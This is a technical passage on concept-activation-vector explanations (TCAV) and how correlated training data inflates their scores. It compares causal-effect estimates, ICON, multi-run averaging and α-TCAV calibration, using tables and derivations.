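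In their simplest dataset, each image contains one bar, whose orientation is the class and whose colour is the concept. In one version, 60 per cent of the horizontal bars and 40 per cent of the vertical ones are red, and the rest are green. A perfect classifier that ignores colour classifies 60 per cent of the red bars and 40 per cent of the green ones as horizontal, so ConExp is 0.2. Changing a bar's colour never changes its classification, so the causal effect is zero.

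Researchers can compute the effect exactly if they generate the images themselves. For each test image, they make a second version with the other colour but the same position and width, then average the differences in the network's output between the two versions. The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is false for mutually exclusive concepts.

For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns a code, a class label and a concept label back into an image. One estimate, Dec-CaCE, decodes the same random code twice, with the concept on and off, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two images. The other, EncDec-CaCE, encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept flipped, and compares the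 classifier's outputs for the original and decoded images. It can explain a chosen set of images, such as the classifier's mistakes.

The autoencoder learns from the same correlated data, so it might add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect and that changing a random dummy label has none. On a dataset of coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and changing the dummy label had an effect of 0.003. They stress that passing these checks doesn't prove the estimate is right.

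### The measured gap

The researchers trained separate classifiers on versions of each dataset with different degrees of correlation. Besides the bars, they used pictures of bathrooms and showers, two scene classes that networks easily confuse, and pasted a fixed object into them. They also trained networks to tell women from men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blonde hair as the concept. They could not control how those photographs were made, so they estimated the reference value with StarGAN, a network that edits hair colour realistically.

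In the table, "60/40" means that 60 per cent of the first class and 40 per cent of the second have the concept.

| Concept and split | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar colour, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bar colour, 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bar colour, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object, 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
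| Pasted object, 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
| Pasted object, 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Blonde hair, 60/40 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| Blonde hair, 99/50 | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.376 | 0.953 |
| Blonde hair, 99/1 | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.752 | 1 |

Another version of the bars had a 90/10 split. The network still gave the same prediction when only the colour changed, so the causal effect of colour was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. With a 99/1 split, the network did use colour, so a high score was justified.

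Dec-CaCE stays close to the reference throughout. EncDec-CaCE is less reliable. It gives 0.30 instead of 0.58 for the bars at 99/1, and 0.04 instead of 0.39 at 99/50.

### How correlated data tilts the CAV

Goyal and colleagues suggest only that the correlation between class and concept probably misleads TCAV. The difference of means shows how this can happen. Let $u$ be the change in activation that the colour red causes, and let $v$ be the difference between the average activations of horizontal and vertical bars. If the analyst takes red and green examples from the biased dataset, the CAV before scaling is on average

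$$w = u + \delta v, \qquad \delta = P(\text{horizontal}\mid\text{red}) - P(\text{horizontal}\mid\text{green})$$

At 60/40, $\delta$ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. For an image with gradient $g$, the sensitivity score before scaling is

$$g\cdot w = g\cdot u + \delta\,(g\cdot v)$$

If the network ignores colour, the first term is zero. The vector $v$ points towards the class "horizontal", so moving along it should raise that class's logit for most images, making the second term positive. TCAV counts only the signs, so a small $\delta$ can produce the same score of 1 as a large one, provided the CAV is precise enough to preserve its sign.

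Using a classifier instead of the difference of means reduces the tilt but does not necessarily remove it. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each coordinate has independent noise with variance 0.1. The difference of means is then about 11 degrees from the pure colour direction, and Fisher's discriminant is about 3 degrees from it. For a network whose gradient points along $v$, both directions still give every image a positive sensitivity.

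According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), CAVs from classifiers often separate the examples accurately while relying heavily on features only correlated with the concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes recovered concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5. Weaker correlations may therefore matter little for detecting a concept, but a correlation of only 0.2, as between colour and class in the 60/40 bars, can be enough to determine the signs that TCAV counts.

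Balancing the probe dataset may not be enough, because the network can also cause the tilt, as in Nicolson and colleagues' red triangle example.

### Why the t-test does not catch it

Both versions of Kim and colleagues' significance test detect scores that differ consistently from chance. Correlated data produces such a difference because every run draws examples with the same bias. Random CAVs have no systematic bias because both of their example groups come from the same pool.

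In random samples of 50 red and 50 green bars from the 60/40 dataset, the share of horizontal bars is on average 0.2 higher in the red group, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the red group has the larger share in roughly 98 per cent of draws. If that difference alone determined the signs, about 98 per cent of the runs would score 1 and the rest 0. With 30 independent runs, the t-statistic would be around 19. More examples or more runs would make the wrong conclusion seem even more certain.

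Goyal and colleagues do not report significance tests, so their numbers alone don't show that the faulty scores would pass one. Schrouff and colleagues ran a significance test using images of bars whose colour was independent of their orientation. Their network classified every test image correctly, and they state that it did not rely on colour. The colour concept was still significant at two of the three layers. Its influence was positive at the first two layers and negative at the third.

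The class and the concept were uncorrelated in this dataset, so confounding in the population cannot explain the high scores for colour. A finite sample may still have had slightly more vertical bars in one colour, and resampling it 100 times would repeat that imbalance. The network may also have been very slightly sensitive to colour, which the test would detect even if the effect was unimportant. The sensitivity scores for colour were indeed smaller than those for orientation.

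Schrouff and colleagues propose a score called integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which keeps the size of the concept's influence. In one version, they subtract a chosen amount of the CAV from an image's activation and measure how much the predicted probability changes. They then average these changes over images instead of counting their signs. On the bars, ICS for colour was close to zero, while ICS for orientation was close to 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

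In a network trained on ImageNet, perceived gender and race had ordinary TCAV scores of 0.85 and 0.91 for the class "basketball", but their ICS scores were indistinguishable from those of CAVs fitted to shuffled labels. With ICS, a small tilt in the CAV gives a small score. But ICS still moves the activation along the same tilted CAV, and the synthetic datasets on which Schrouff and colleagues compared it with TCAV had no correlation between concept and class. Those tests therefore provide little evidence about how ICS behaves under strong confounding.

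### Comparing a share of signs with a change in probability

Goyal and colleagues write that the baseline methods "tend to overestimate the importance of the concept", but they do not measure calibration, so their results can't show how overconfident TCAV is.

The table's two columns measure different quantities, so the gap between them is also not the size of an error. The TCAV score is a share of signs and is neutral at 0.5, while the causal effect is a difference in probability and is neutral at 0. The score of 0.76 for the 60/40 bars is therefore 0.26 from neutral. Some researchers rescale the TCAV score to $|\text{score} - 0.5|/0.5$, which turns 0.76 into 0.52, but this aligns only the neutral points. If adding stripes raised the zebra probability from 0.900 to 0.901 in every image, the causal effect would be 0.001, and a TCAV score of 1 would still be correct because the influence is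 positive every time.

Goyal et al. also leave unclear which scale their TCAV scores use. For bars with no correlation between colour and orientation, they report a score of zero and interpret it as no importance. On the usual scale, zero would mean that no sensitivity was positive. On the coloured digits, where they average absolute changes over ten classes, TCAV ranges from 0.117 to 0.16 and the true effect from 0.058 to 0.094. They give no formula for converting TCAV scores to that scale.

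The comparison is fairest when the true effect is zero. A concept that the network ignores should score 0.5, or 0 if the scores have been rescaled, so 0.76 and 1.0 are both too high. But the effect may only appear to be zero, because Goyal and colleagues measure changes in probability, while TCAV normally uses the gradient of the logit. If repainting a bar raised its logit from 10 to 11, its probability would rise only from 0.99995 to 0.99998. The causal effect would round to 0.00 even though colour influenced the logit. Repeating the exact calculation with logits would show whether the network ignored colour completely.

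The reference effects for the pasted object and for blonde hair at 60/40 are small but positive, so the scores of 0.723 and 0.755 have the right direction. The table can't show that these scores are wrong as shares of inputs with a positive sign, but they would mislead a reader who took them for the strength of the influence.

TCAV scores also rank the versions within each dataset almost correctly by causal effect. This gives TCAV only limited support, because ConExp ranks them about as well. Stronger correlation in the training data makes the network rely more on the concept and also tilts the CAV further.

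### Concepts the network does use

A method that gives high scores too easily may still be good at finding real influences. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using networks they had trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant if adding the signal to images of other classes changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but it was less effective at detecting the blur.

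They also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to deploy. Only TCAV helped participants detect a faulty network, and only if the signal was visible and they had been told about it beforehand. This supports using TCAV to check a specific suspicion, but it doesn't show that a high score proves the suspicion, since these networks did use the signal.

### A test on restaurant reviews

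Synthetic bars are unlike the data in most uses of concept explanations. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a larger test that uses natural text. The researchers started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them, changing only one aspect at a time: food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, a rewriter might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keep the description of a rude waiter. Five people checked each of the resulting 15,089 texts. In 99 per cent of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

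The researchers then trained language models to predict a review's star rating. The true effect of an edit is the change in the model's probability for each of the five ratings between the two versions of the review. Each explanation method had to predict these changes.

The simple baseline finds another review with the aspect labels that the edited review would have, and uses the model's output for that review. S-Learner fits a regression from all the aspect labels to the model's output. INLP repeatedly removes from the activations the directions that predict the concept. The table shows the average errors for BERT, from the appendix of *CEBaB*. The direction error is the cosine distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for unrelated directions. The size error compares only the lengths of the two lists as vectors, and the combined error is the distance between the two lists.

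| Method | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ConExp | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Only S-Learner and INLP matched or beat the baseline on any of the three measures. CausaLM and ConceptSHAP did worse than the baseline on all three. TCAV did no better than a random guess on direction, either for this model or for the three others that Abraham and colleagues explained.

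The test puts TCAV at a disadvantage that has little to do with confounding. The baseline and S-Learner receive information about whether the food changes from bad to good or from good to bad, but TCAV does not. It uses the same CAV for "food" in both cases, although the real effects are roughly opposite. If both directions are equally common, good predictions for one cancel bad predictions for the other, and the average direction error stays near 1 regardless of the CAV.

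The adapted version of TCAV also outputs raw sensitivities instead of the fraction that are positive. These don't depend on how far a rewritten review moves the activation, so the size error is hard to interpret too. Still, the results show that these sensitivities can't be used to estimate the effect of rewriting a review.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that CEBaB has only short reviews and four concepts with simple relationships, and that human rewrites only approximate the true effects. They specify in equations how concepts influence one another and have a language model write the texts, including CVs and descriptions of patients. When they change one concept, they also update the concepts that depend on it, so the effect includes indirect influences that Goyal and colleagues' definition excludes.

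Toker and colleagues also measure whether a method ranks larger effects above smaller ones, which avoids the problem of different scales. Matching methods, which are related to the CEBaB baseline, performed best overall but could still be improved considerably.

### Choosing examples from one class

Using only horizontal bars as the red and green examples should remove the tilt from the CAV. Both groups then have the same share of horizontal bars, so $\delta$ is zero and the class direction drops out of the formula. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends this approach for CAVs that represent a confounder, and warns that a difference of means fitted across classes mixes the confounder with the concepts that define the class.

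This requires enough examples of both kinds within one class. At a 99/1 split, 5,000 horizontal bars include only 50 green ones. Using only one class also doesn't balance other features, such as the background, that may accompany the concept within it.

### Two-stage regression

In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2021) correct the concept labels instead. They consider a hidden factor, such as lighting, that affects both the picture and the person labelling it. For example, one photograph of a pelagic cormorant had a greenish tint, and the annotator marked the bird's back and upper tail as green. For the species as a whole, those two labels averaged only 0.12 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

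Their method borrows from instrumental variables, a technique economists use to remove hidden influences. It first predicts the concept labels from the class alone, which replaces the cormorant's wrong label with the average for its species. It then trains a network to predict these corrected labels from the image. A second network predicts the class from the corrected concepts.

On 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 concepts, the correction raised the share of cases in which the correct species was among the five most likely predictions from 39.5 to 49.3 per cent. It also raised the correlation between the concepts predicted from images and those predicted from species from 0.406 to 0.508. These gains are partly a result of the method's design, because the corrected labels come from the species. A more direct test used synthetic data, where the true concepts were known. The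 correction brought the estimates closer to the true concepts, while adding data without the correction did not remove the bias.

The method assumes that the hidden factor is independent of the class, but Goyal and colleagues' problem is a concept that is correlated with the class. In the 60/40 bars, the first stage would replace every colour label with 0.6 for horizontal bars and 0.4 for vertical ones. A CAV fitted to these labels would separate only the two orientations, so the correction would make the confounding worse. Bahadori and Heckerman note that the right method depends on which assumptions suit the problem. They also say their corrected labels could be used in TCAV, but their experiments use only networks that predict concepts as an intermediate step.

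### ICON decomposition

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that evaluates correlated concepts together, so that crediting one leaves less credit for the others. The analyst labels each image in a set for every available concept and for the outcome that the network predicts. ICON then finds a weighted combination of the activations and a weighted combination of the labels that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what these combinations explain and repeats the search on the remainder.

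For each combination of activations, ICON adds the labels one at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight. It attributes to each label only the variance that the earlier ones have not explained. The result is the share of a layer's variance explained by each concept, by the outcome, and by none of them. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing or that the layer stores it in a non-linear form.

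Rane and colleagues tested ICON on 90 networks trained on simulated images, using a pool of 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the images. They scored each method's error from 0 (perfect agreement with the true importances) to 1 (complete disagreement). ICON's average error was 0.34 and 0.22 at the last two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. However, the true importances were also shares of variance, so part of the error for CAVs reflects the difference in scale, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge.

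A test on skin photographs is closer to the case of the ignored colour. The researchers trained a network on photographs with no visible microscope lens, so it could not have learned to use the lens as a shortcut. They then added an artificial lens to some of the images used for the explanation, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1 per cent of the importance at the last two layers. A linear probe gave it up to 12 per cent, and the scores of two versions of TCAV also stayed high.

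In a second test, they added a timestamp that no network had seen in training and correlated it with a lens that the network did use. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1 per cent of the total importance. TCAV with the difference of means gave it about 9 per cent, and ordinary TCAV gave it between 0.5 and 11 per cent, depending on the set of images. The total covered nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, so an equal split would give each 5.6 per cent. ICON did detect the lens when it was a real shortcut, as its importance at the logit rose from about zero to 43 per cent when the share of melanoma training images with a lens rose from 0 to 90 per cent.

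ICON's low rate of false alarms depends on a rule for dividing credit that can also hide a real influence. Suppose a logit depends on standardised orientation and colour, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and the data has the 99/1 split, a correlation of 0.98. ICON would credit orientation first and give colour less than 1 per cent of the credit. The data contains too few exceptions to separate the two influences reliably, and any method that only observes such data must divide the shared part by some convention.

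Rane and colleagues therefore recommend checking ICON's results with separate tests. They did so for a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0 per cent accuracy. ICON attributed the network's final output mainly to the person's sex, while a linear probe also pointed to several health-related concepts. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

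## Averaging several vectors and calibrating the score

Confounding affects every draw of examples in the same way, so repeating an analysis can't remove it. Repetition does reduce the noise that differs from one draw to the next. That is the purpose of multi-run TCAV, which Kim and colleagues recommended from the start. The analyst fits $s$ CAVs, each to its own set of reference examples, computes a TCAV score $T_j$ with each one, and reports the average:

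$$T_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} T_j$$

The CAVs form an ensemble. For each image of the class, a positive sensitivity score from a CAV counts as 1 and any other score as 0, and the ensemble averages these values. If seven of ten CAVs give a zebra image a positive score, the image counts as 0.7. A borderline image counts as about 0.5, whereas a single CAV would count it as 1 or 0.

### How the variance falls with the number of runs

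If the runs are independent and each score has variance $V$, the average of $s$ scores has variance $V/s$. Ten runs therefore cut the variance by a factor of ten and the standard deviation by a factor of about three. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, dividing a fixed total of 2,000 random reference examples equally among the runs. For each number of runs, they computed the average score ten times and measured its variance, then repeated this procedure ten times. The variance fell as the number of runs grew, consistent with $1/s$. They conclude that several runs of modest size give a more stable TCAV score than one run with all 2,000 references.

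With a fixed total, more runs also mean fewer references for each run, and this works against the averaging. The curves $a/N + b$ that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted to single runs, where $b$ is the floor, show how the two effects combine. Dividing a total of $R$ references among $s$ runs then gives

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a}{R/s} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s}$$

The first term does not depend on the number of runs, so splitting the references reduces only the floor. For the SVM at "layer3" of ResNet-50, the floor makes up most of the variance. The fitted curve implies a standard deviation of 0.074 for one run with 2,000 references and 0.024 for ten runs with 200 each. For the difference of means at the same layer, the standard deviations are 0.013 and 0.007, a gain few analysts would notice. The single-run values extrapolate well beyond the 300 references used in the largest experiments.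 In BERT's layer 4, where the difference of means has a floor of practically zero, splitting would not change the variance.

Splitting also changes the score. A run with fewer references has a noisier CAV, which more often gives an image the wrong sign, so the image's share of positive votes over many such runs moves towards 0.5. The next table shows the expected vote and its standard deviation for a single image, using the normal approximation from the section on reference examples. Each column uses a different ratio of the image's underlying sensitivity to the noise from a single reference example.

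| Runs × references | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.02 | Ratio 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2,000 | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.81 ± 0.39 | 1.00 ± 0.002 |
| 10 × 200 | 0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.61 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.09 |
| 40 × 50 | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.76 ± 0.07 |
| 200 × 10 | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |

Splitting clearly helps for the neutral image in the first column. For the image with a ratio of 0.1, one large run is almost always right, and splitting makes the vote less stable and less decisive. A class usually contains images of both kinds, so the gains and losses can roughly cancel.

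The right-hand column also shows why multi-run scores from different studies may not be comparable. The image scores 0.76 with 50 references per run and 0.92 with 200. Adding runs of the same size doesn't narrow this gap, because it makes each average more precise without changing the value it converges to. A paper that reports a multi-run score therefore needs to state the number of references per run as well as the number of runs.

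### Averaging the vectors

An analyst can also average the CAVs themselves and then compute one score. The result may differ from the average of the separate scores in multi-run TCAV. Suppose three CAVs give an image sensitivities of 0.5, −0.1 and −0.1. Only one of the three is positive, so the image counts as 0.33 in multi-run TCAV. The average vector gives it a sensitivity of 0.1, which is positive, so the image counts as 1.

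Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, averaged vectors to make CAVs less dependent on the random seed. They fine-tuned three image classifiers on 20 ImageNet categories and fitted CAVs for fins, cat's tail and cat's fur. They then ranked the test images by sensitivity score and measured recall, the share of relevant images that the CAV retrieved. For the tail concept, the relevant images showed two kinds of cat, and recall with ordinary CAVs in VGG16 ranged from 18 to 86 per cent over 50 random seeds.

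Their remedy is to fit ten linear models to different random draws and average the ten weight vectors to get the CAV's direction. They also shift every input slightly in the direction that raises the network's prediction, which moves the concept and reference activations further apart. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of recall over the 50 seeds, in per cent, for ordinary CAVs and CAVs with both changes.

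| Concept | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 18 ± 11 → 77 ± 3 | 44 ± 19 → 62 ± 6 | 37 ± 22 → 65 ± 11 |
| Tail | 52 ± 21 → 81 ± 6 | 67 ± 15 → 77 ± 4 | 42 ± 15 → 60 ± 5 |
| Fur | 43 ± 11 → 56 ± 4 | 56 ± 18 → 72 ± 5 | (see below) |

The published values for fur in AlexNet are identical to those for VGG16, which is probably a copying error, so the table omits them.

The standard deviation fell by a factor of two to four. Averaging ten independent vectors would reduce the noise by a factor of about 3.2, and a less noisy direction should also rank images better. Averaging alone might therefore explain much of the improvement, but Soni and colleagues did not test averaging without the shifted inputs. Another variant replaced the references with vectors at right angles to the concept activations. It sometimes gave higher recall, but usually varied more between seeds than the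 version in the table.

Increasing the number of draws from ten to 100 did not improve stability further. If the draws had caused all the remaining variation, it should have shrunk by another factor of three, so some of it probably has another source. The results also may not carry over to TCAV scores, because Soni and colleagues used random inputs instead of photographs as references, and because recall depends on how a CAV ranks images, while TCAV counts the signs of the images' sensitivities.

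With the difference of means, if several runs are equally large and share no examples, averaging their vectors before scaling to length one gives exactly the vector computed from all the examples together. With an SVM, the averaged vector differs from the one trained on all the examples, and averaging also reduces the effect of the optimiser's randomness, as Martin found.

### Replacing the hard vote

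Averaging votes softens the all-or-nothing treatment of borderline images, but it pays for this with noisier CAVs. Schnoor and colleagues propose to fit one CAV to all the examples and soften the vote directly. Their method, α-TCAV, starts from a simple model of the sensitivity score of one image. If the analyst redraws all the examples, the score $S$ varies as

$$S \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\mu,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)$$

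Here $\mu$ is the image's underlying sensitivity, $\sigma^2$ measures the noise, and $N$ is now the total number of concept and reference examples. The normal distribution and the $1/N$ variance carry over from the earlier analysis of reference examples.

An ordinary hard vote is then a Bernoulli variable, like the toss of a biased coin, and its probability of coming up 1 is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

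where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The mean of the vote is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. In multi-run TCAV, each of the $s$ runs gets $n = N/s$ examples, so its probability of a positive vote is $q = \Phi(\sqrt n\,\mu/\sigma)$. The number of positive votes follows a binomial distribution, and dividing it by $s$ gives a score with mean $q$ and variance $q(1-q)/s$.

α-TCAV replaces the hard vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 where $S = 0$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how steep it is. A very large $\alpha$ brings back the hard vote, except that a sensitivity of exactly zero now counts as 0.5 instead of 0. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every image scores 0.5, which is perfectly stable and useless.

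To choose a sensible $\alpha$, one needs the expected value of the soft vote. It has a neat derivation. Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable that is independent of the examples. For a given $S$, the vote $\Phi(\alpha S)$ is the probability that $Z$ is smaller than $\alpha S$. Averaged over all draws of the examples, it is the probability that $Z - \alpha S$ is negative. This difference is normal with mean $-\alpha\mu$ and variance $1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2/N$, so

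$$\mathbb E[\Phi(\alpha S)] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2/N}}\right)$$

### Matching the multi-run score with one vector

One choice, $\alpha^*$, gives the soft vote the same mean as multi-run TCAV. Setting the expression above equal to $\Phi(\sqrt n\,\mu/\sigma)$ and solving for $\alpha$ yields

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 - 1/s}} = \frac{\sqrt N}{\sigma\sqrt{s-1}}$$

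The single vector achieves this mean with a smaller variance, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the analyst knows the sensitivity $S$ from all $N$ examples but not how the examples would be divided into runs. The sensitivity in any one run is then normal around $S$, with variance $\sigma^2/n - \sigma^2/N = \sigma^2(s-1)/N$. The probability that it is positive is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,S}{\sigma\sqrt{s-1}}\right) = \Phi(\alpha^* S)$$

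In this model, the $\alpha^*$ vote is the multi-run vote averaged over all the ways of dividing the examples into runs. Multi-run TCAV uses one random division, which adds noise unrelated to the concept.

The reduction in variance is moderate. For a neutral image ($\mu = 0$), the variance of the $\alpha^*$ vote is two thirds of the multi-run variance with two runs, and the fraction falls towards $2/\pi$, or 64 per cent, as the number of runs grows. An earlier version of *α-TCAV* claimed a reduction of more than half, but it used the logistic function instead of $\Phi$ and an approximate formula for the variance. With five runs and a neutral image, the approximation gives a variance of 0.024, while the exact value for $\Phi$ is 0.032.

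### A vote that is a probability

One choice of $\alpha$ matches the multi-run mean, but Schnoor and colleagues consider that mean underconfident because each run leaves out most of the examples. Their other choice turns the vote into the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive, given all the examples.

The derivation uses Bayes' theorem with a flat prior, which treats every value of $\mu$ as equally plausible beforehand. After the analyst observes $S$, the distribution of $\mu$ is normal with mean $S$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. Hence

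$$P(\mu > 0 \mid S) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,S}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt N}{\sigma}$$

This is steeper than $\alpha^*$ by a factor of $\sqrt{s-1}$. The two are equal for two runs, and splitting the same budget into more runs makes the multi-run score more underconfident.

The table is for an analyst who considers five runs. The middle column gives the expected vote for an image with $\sqrt N\,\mu/\sigma = 1$, whose underlying sensitivity is as large as the noise that remains with all the examples. The last column gives the variance of the vote for a neutral image.

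| Method | Expected vote when √N·μ/σ = 1 | Variance when μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One hard vote | Φ(1) = 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Multi-run, five runs | Φ(1/√5) = 0.67 | 0.05 |
| α*, matched to five runs | Φ(1/√5) = 0.67 | 0.03 |
| α† | Φ(1/√2) = 0.76 | 0.083 |

The variances of the soft votes at $\mu = 0$ come from the formula

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2}{1+\kappa^2}\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

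with $\kappa = 1/2$ for $\alpha^*$ and $\kappa = 1$ for $\alpha^\dagger$.

A hard vote has the highest expected vote here but is still wrong in 16 per cent of draws, so the expected vote does not measure quality. The Brier score is more informative because it penalises both wrong and underconfident votes. The next table gives Brier scores under the normal model for the claim that $\mu$ is positive, for images where the claim is true. Lower scores are better.

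| √N·μ/σ | Always 0.5 | One hard vote | Five runs | α* | α† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

No method is best in every row. A constant 0.5 is best for an almost neutral image, and the hard vote is best for one with a strong influence. Schnoor and colleagues likewise find that the steepness with the smallest squared error for a given $\mu$ depends on $N$. If the flat prior is reasonable, $\alpha^\dagger$ gives the best average Brier score when the analyst has no idea which row applies.

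Most concepts an analyst might try have little to do with a given class, so sensitivities close to zero may be much more common than a flat prior implies. Suppose the underlying sensitivities are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the noise in $S$. Then an image with an $\alpha^\dagger$ vote of 0.90 has a positive underlying sensitivity only about 82 per cent of the time. The vote is still overconfident, though much less so than a hard 1. This overconfidence decreases as $N$ grows, because the noise shrinks while the spread of the underlying sensitivities stays the same.

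### Each image has its own uncertainty

The noise differs between images, so a single value of $\alpha$ can't calibrate every image's score. An image with a long gradient has a large sensitivity score and a large error in that score. α-TCAV therefore divides each image's score by the score's standard deviation $\tau(x)$, and the calibrated vote becomes $\Phi(S(x)/\tau(x))$.

For the difference of means, $\tau(x)$ is easy to estimate. The analyst takes the dot product of the image's gradient $g$ with the activation of every concept and reference example. If $v_c$ and $v_r$ are the variances of these products within the two groups, and $n_c$ and $n_r$ the numbers of examples, then

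$$\tau(x)^2 = \frac{v_c}{n_c} + \frac{v_r}{n_r}$$

The ratio $S/\tau$ is the usual statistic for comparing two group averages, which here are the average projections of the concept and reference examples onto the gradient.

For example, the hard votes of the five zebra images from the first section gave a TCAV score of 0.8. Suppose each of the two numbers in the CAV has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that $\tau$ is half the length of the gradient.

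| Zebra image | Sensitivity S | Uncertainty τ | S/τ | Hard vote | Calibrated vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 1.97 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 1.79 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 4 | −0.34 | 0.25 | −1.33 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.55 |

The average is now 0.69. Image 1 has almost three times the sensitivity of image 3, but their votes are nearly equal because image 1's score is also much more uncertain. If the analyst had used image 1's uncertainty for all five images, image 3's vote would have been only 0.76. Image 5 hardly counts either way, which is appropriate because its evidence is weak.

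The 0.69 estimates the share of zebra images whose underlying sensitivity is positive. Like any TCAV score, it is not the probability that stripes matter for zebras.

The earlier version of *α-TCAV* estimated the noise differently, so code based on it is worth checking. In place of the sampling noise, it used the spread of sensitivity scores across images, measured with a single CAV. The two are largely unrelated, because real differences between zebras remain however precisely the analyst knows the CAV. The sample size also cancels out of the resulting formula, so the vote would be as soft with a million examples as with a thousand, and it would not be the probability that the derivation is meant to produce.

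### Calibrated but not repeatable

Calibration does not make the score of a neutral concept stable. If $\mu = 0$, the ratio $S/\tau$ is a standard normal variable, so applying $\Phi$ to it gives a number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One analysis in ten will therefore give a vote above 0.9, and another one in ten will give a vote below 0.1. The votes of two analysts with separate samples will differ by 1/3 on average, however many examples each collects.

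The calibrated vote equals one minus the p-value of a one-sided test of whether the sensitivity is positive, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is exactly true. More data shrinks $S$ and $\tau$ at the same rate, so the spread of their ratio stays the same.

Averaging over a class helps only if the images' errors differ. In the two-number layer where the network ignores colour, the errors are identical, so every image in the class gets the same vote. With $\alpha^\dagger$, the score for colour can be any number from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1, but its standard deviation falls only from 0.5 to 0.29.

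An analyst who mainly wants repeatable results can use a flatter curve. If $\alpha$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, the vote for a neutral image settles at 0.5, because $S$ shrinks and the curve doesn't get steeper. But images with a small but real influence also stay close to 0.5, even when the data leaves no doubt about its sign. The analyst then has to choose $\alpha$ by judging how large a sensitivity must be to matter, because calibration can't determine that.

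### The test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested these scores in the bird-photograph experiment described earlier, using networks from three training seeds and budgets of 40 to 400 examples. That range is wide enough to affect the scores noticeably. In the normal model, an image whose $S/\tau$ is about 0.5 at 40 examples would have a value of about 1 at 160 and 1.6 at 400. The image's expected $\alpha^\dagger$ vote rises from 0.64 to 0.76 and then 0.87, while the expected vote from five runs rises from 0.59 to 0.67 and then 0.76.

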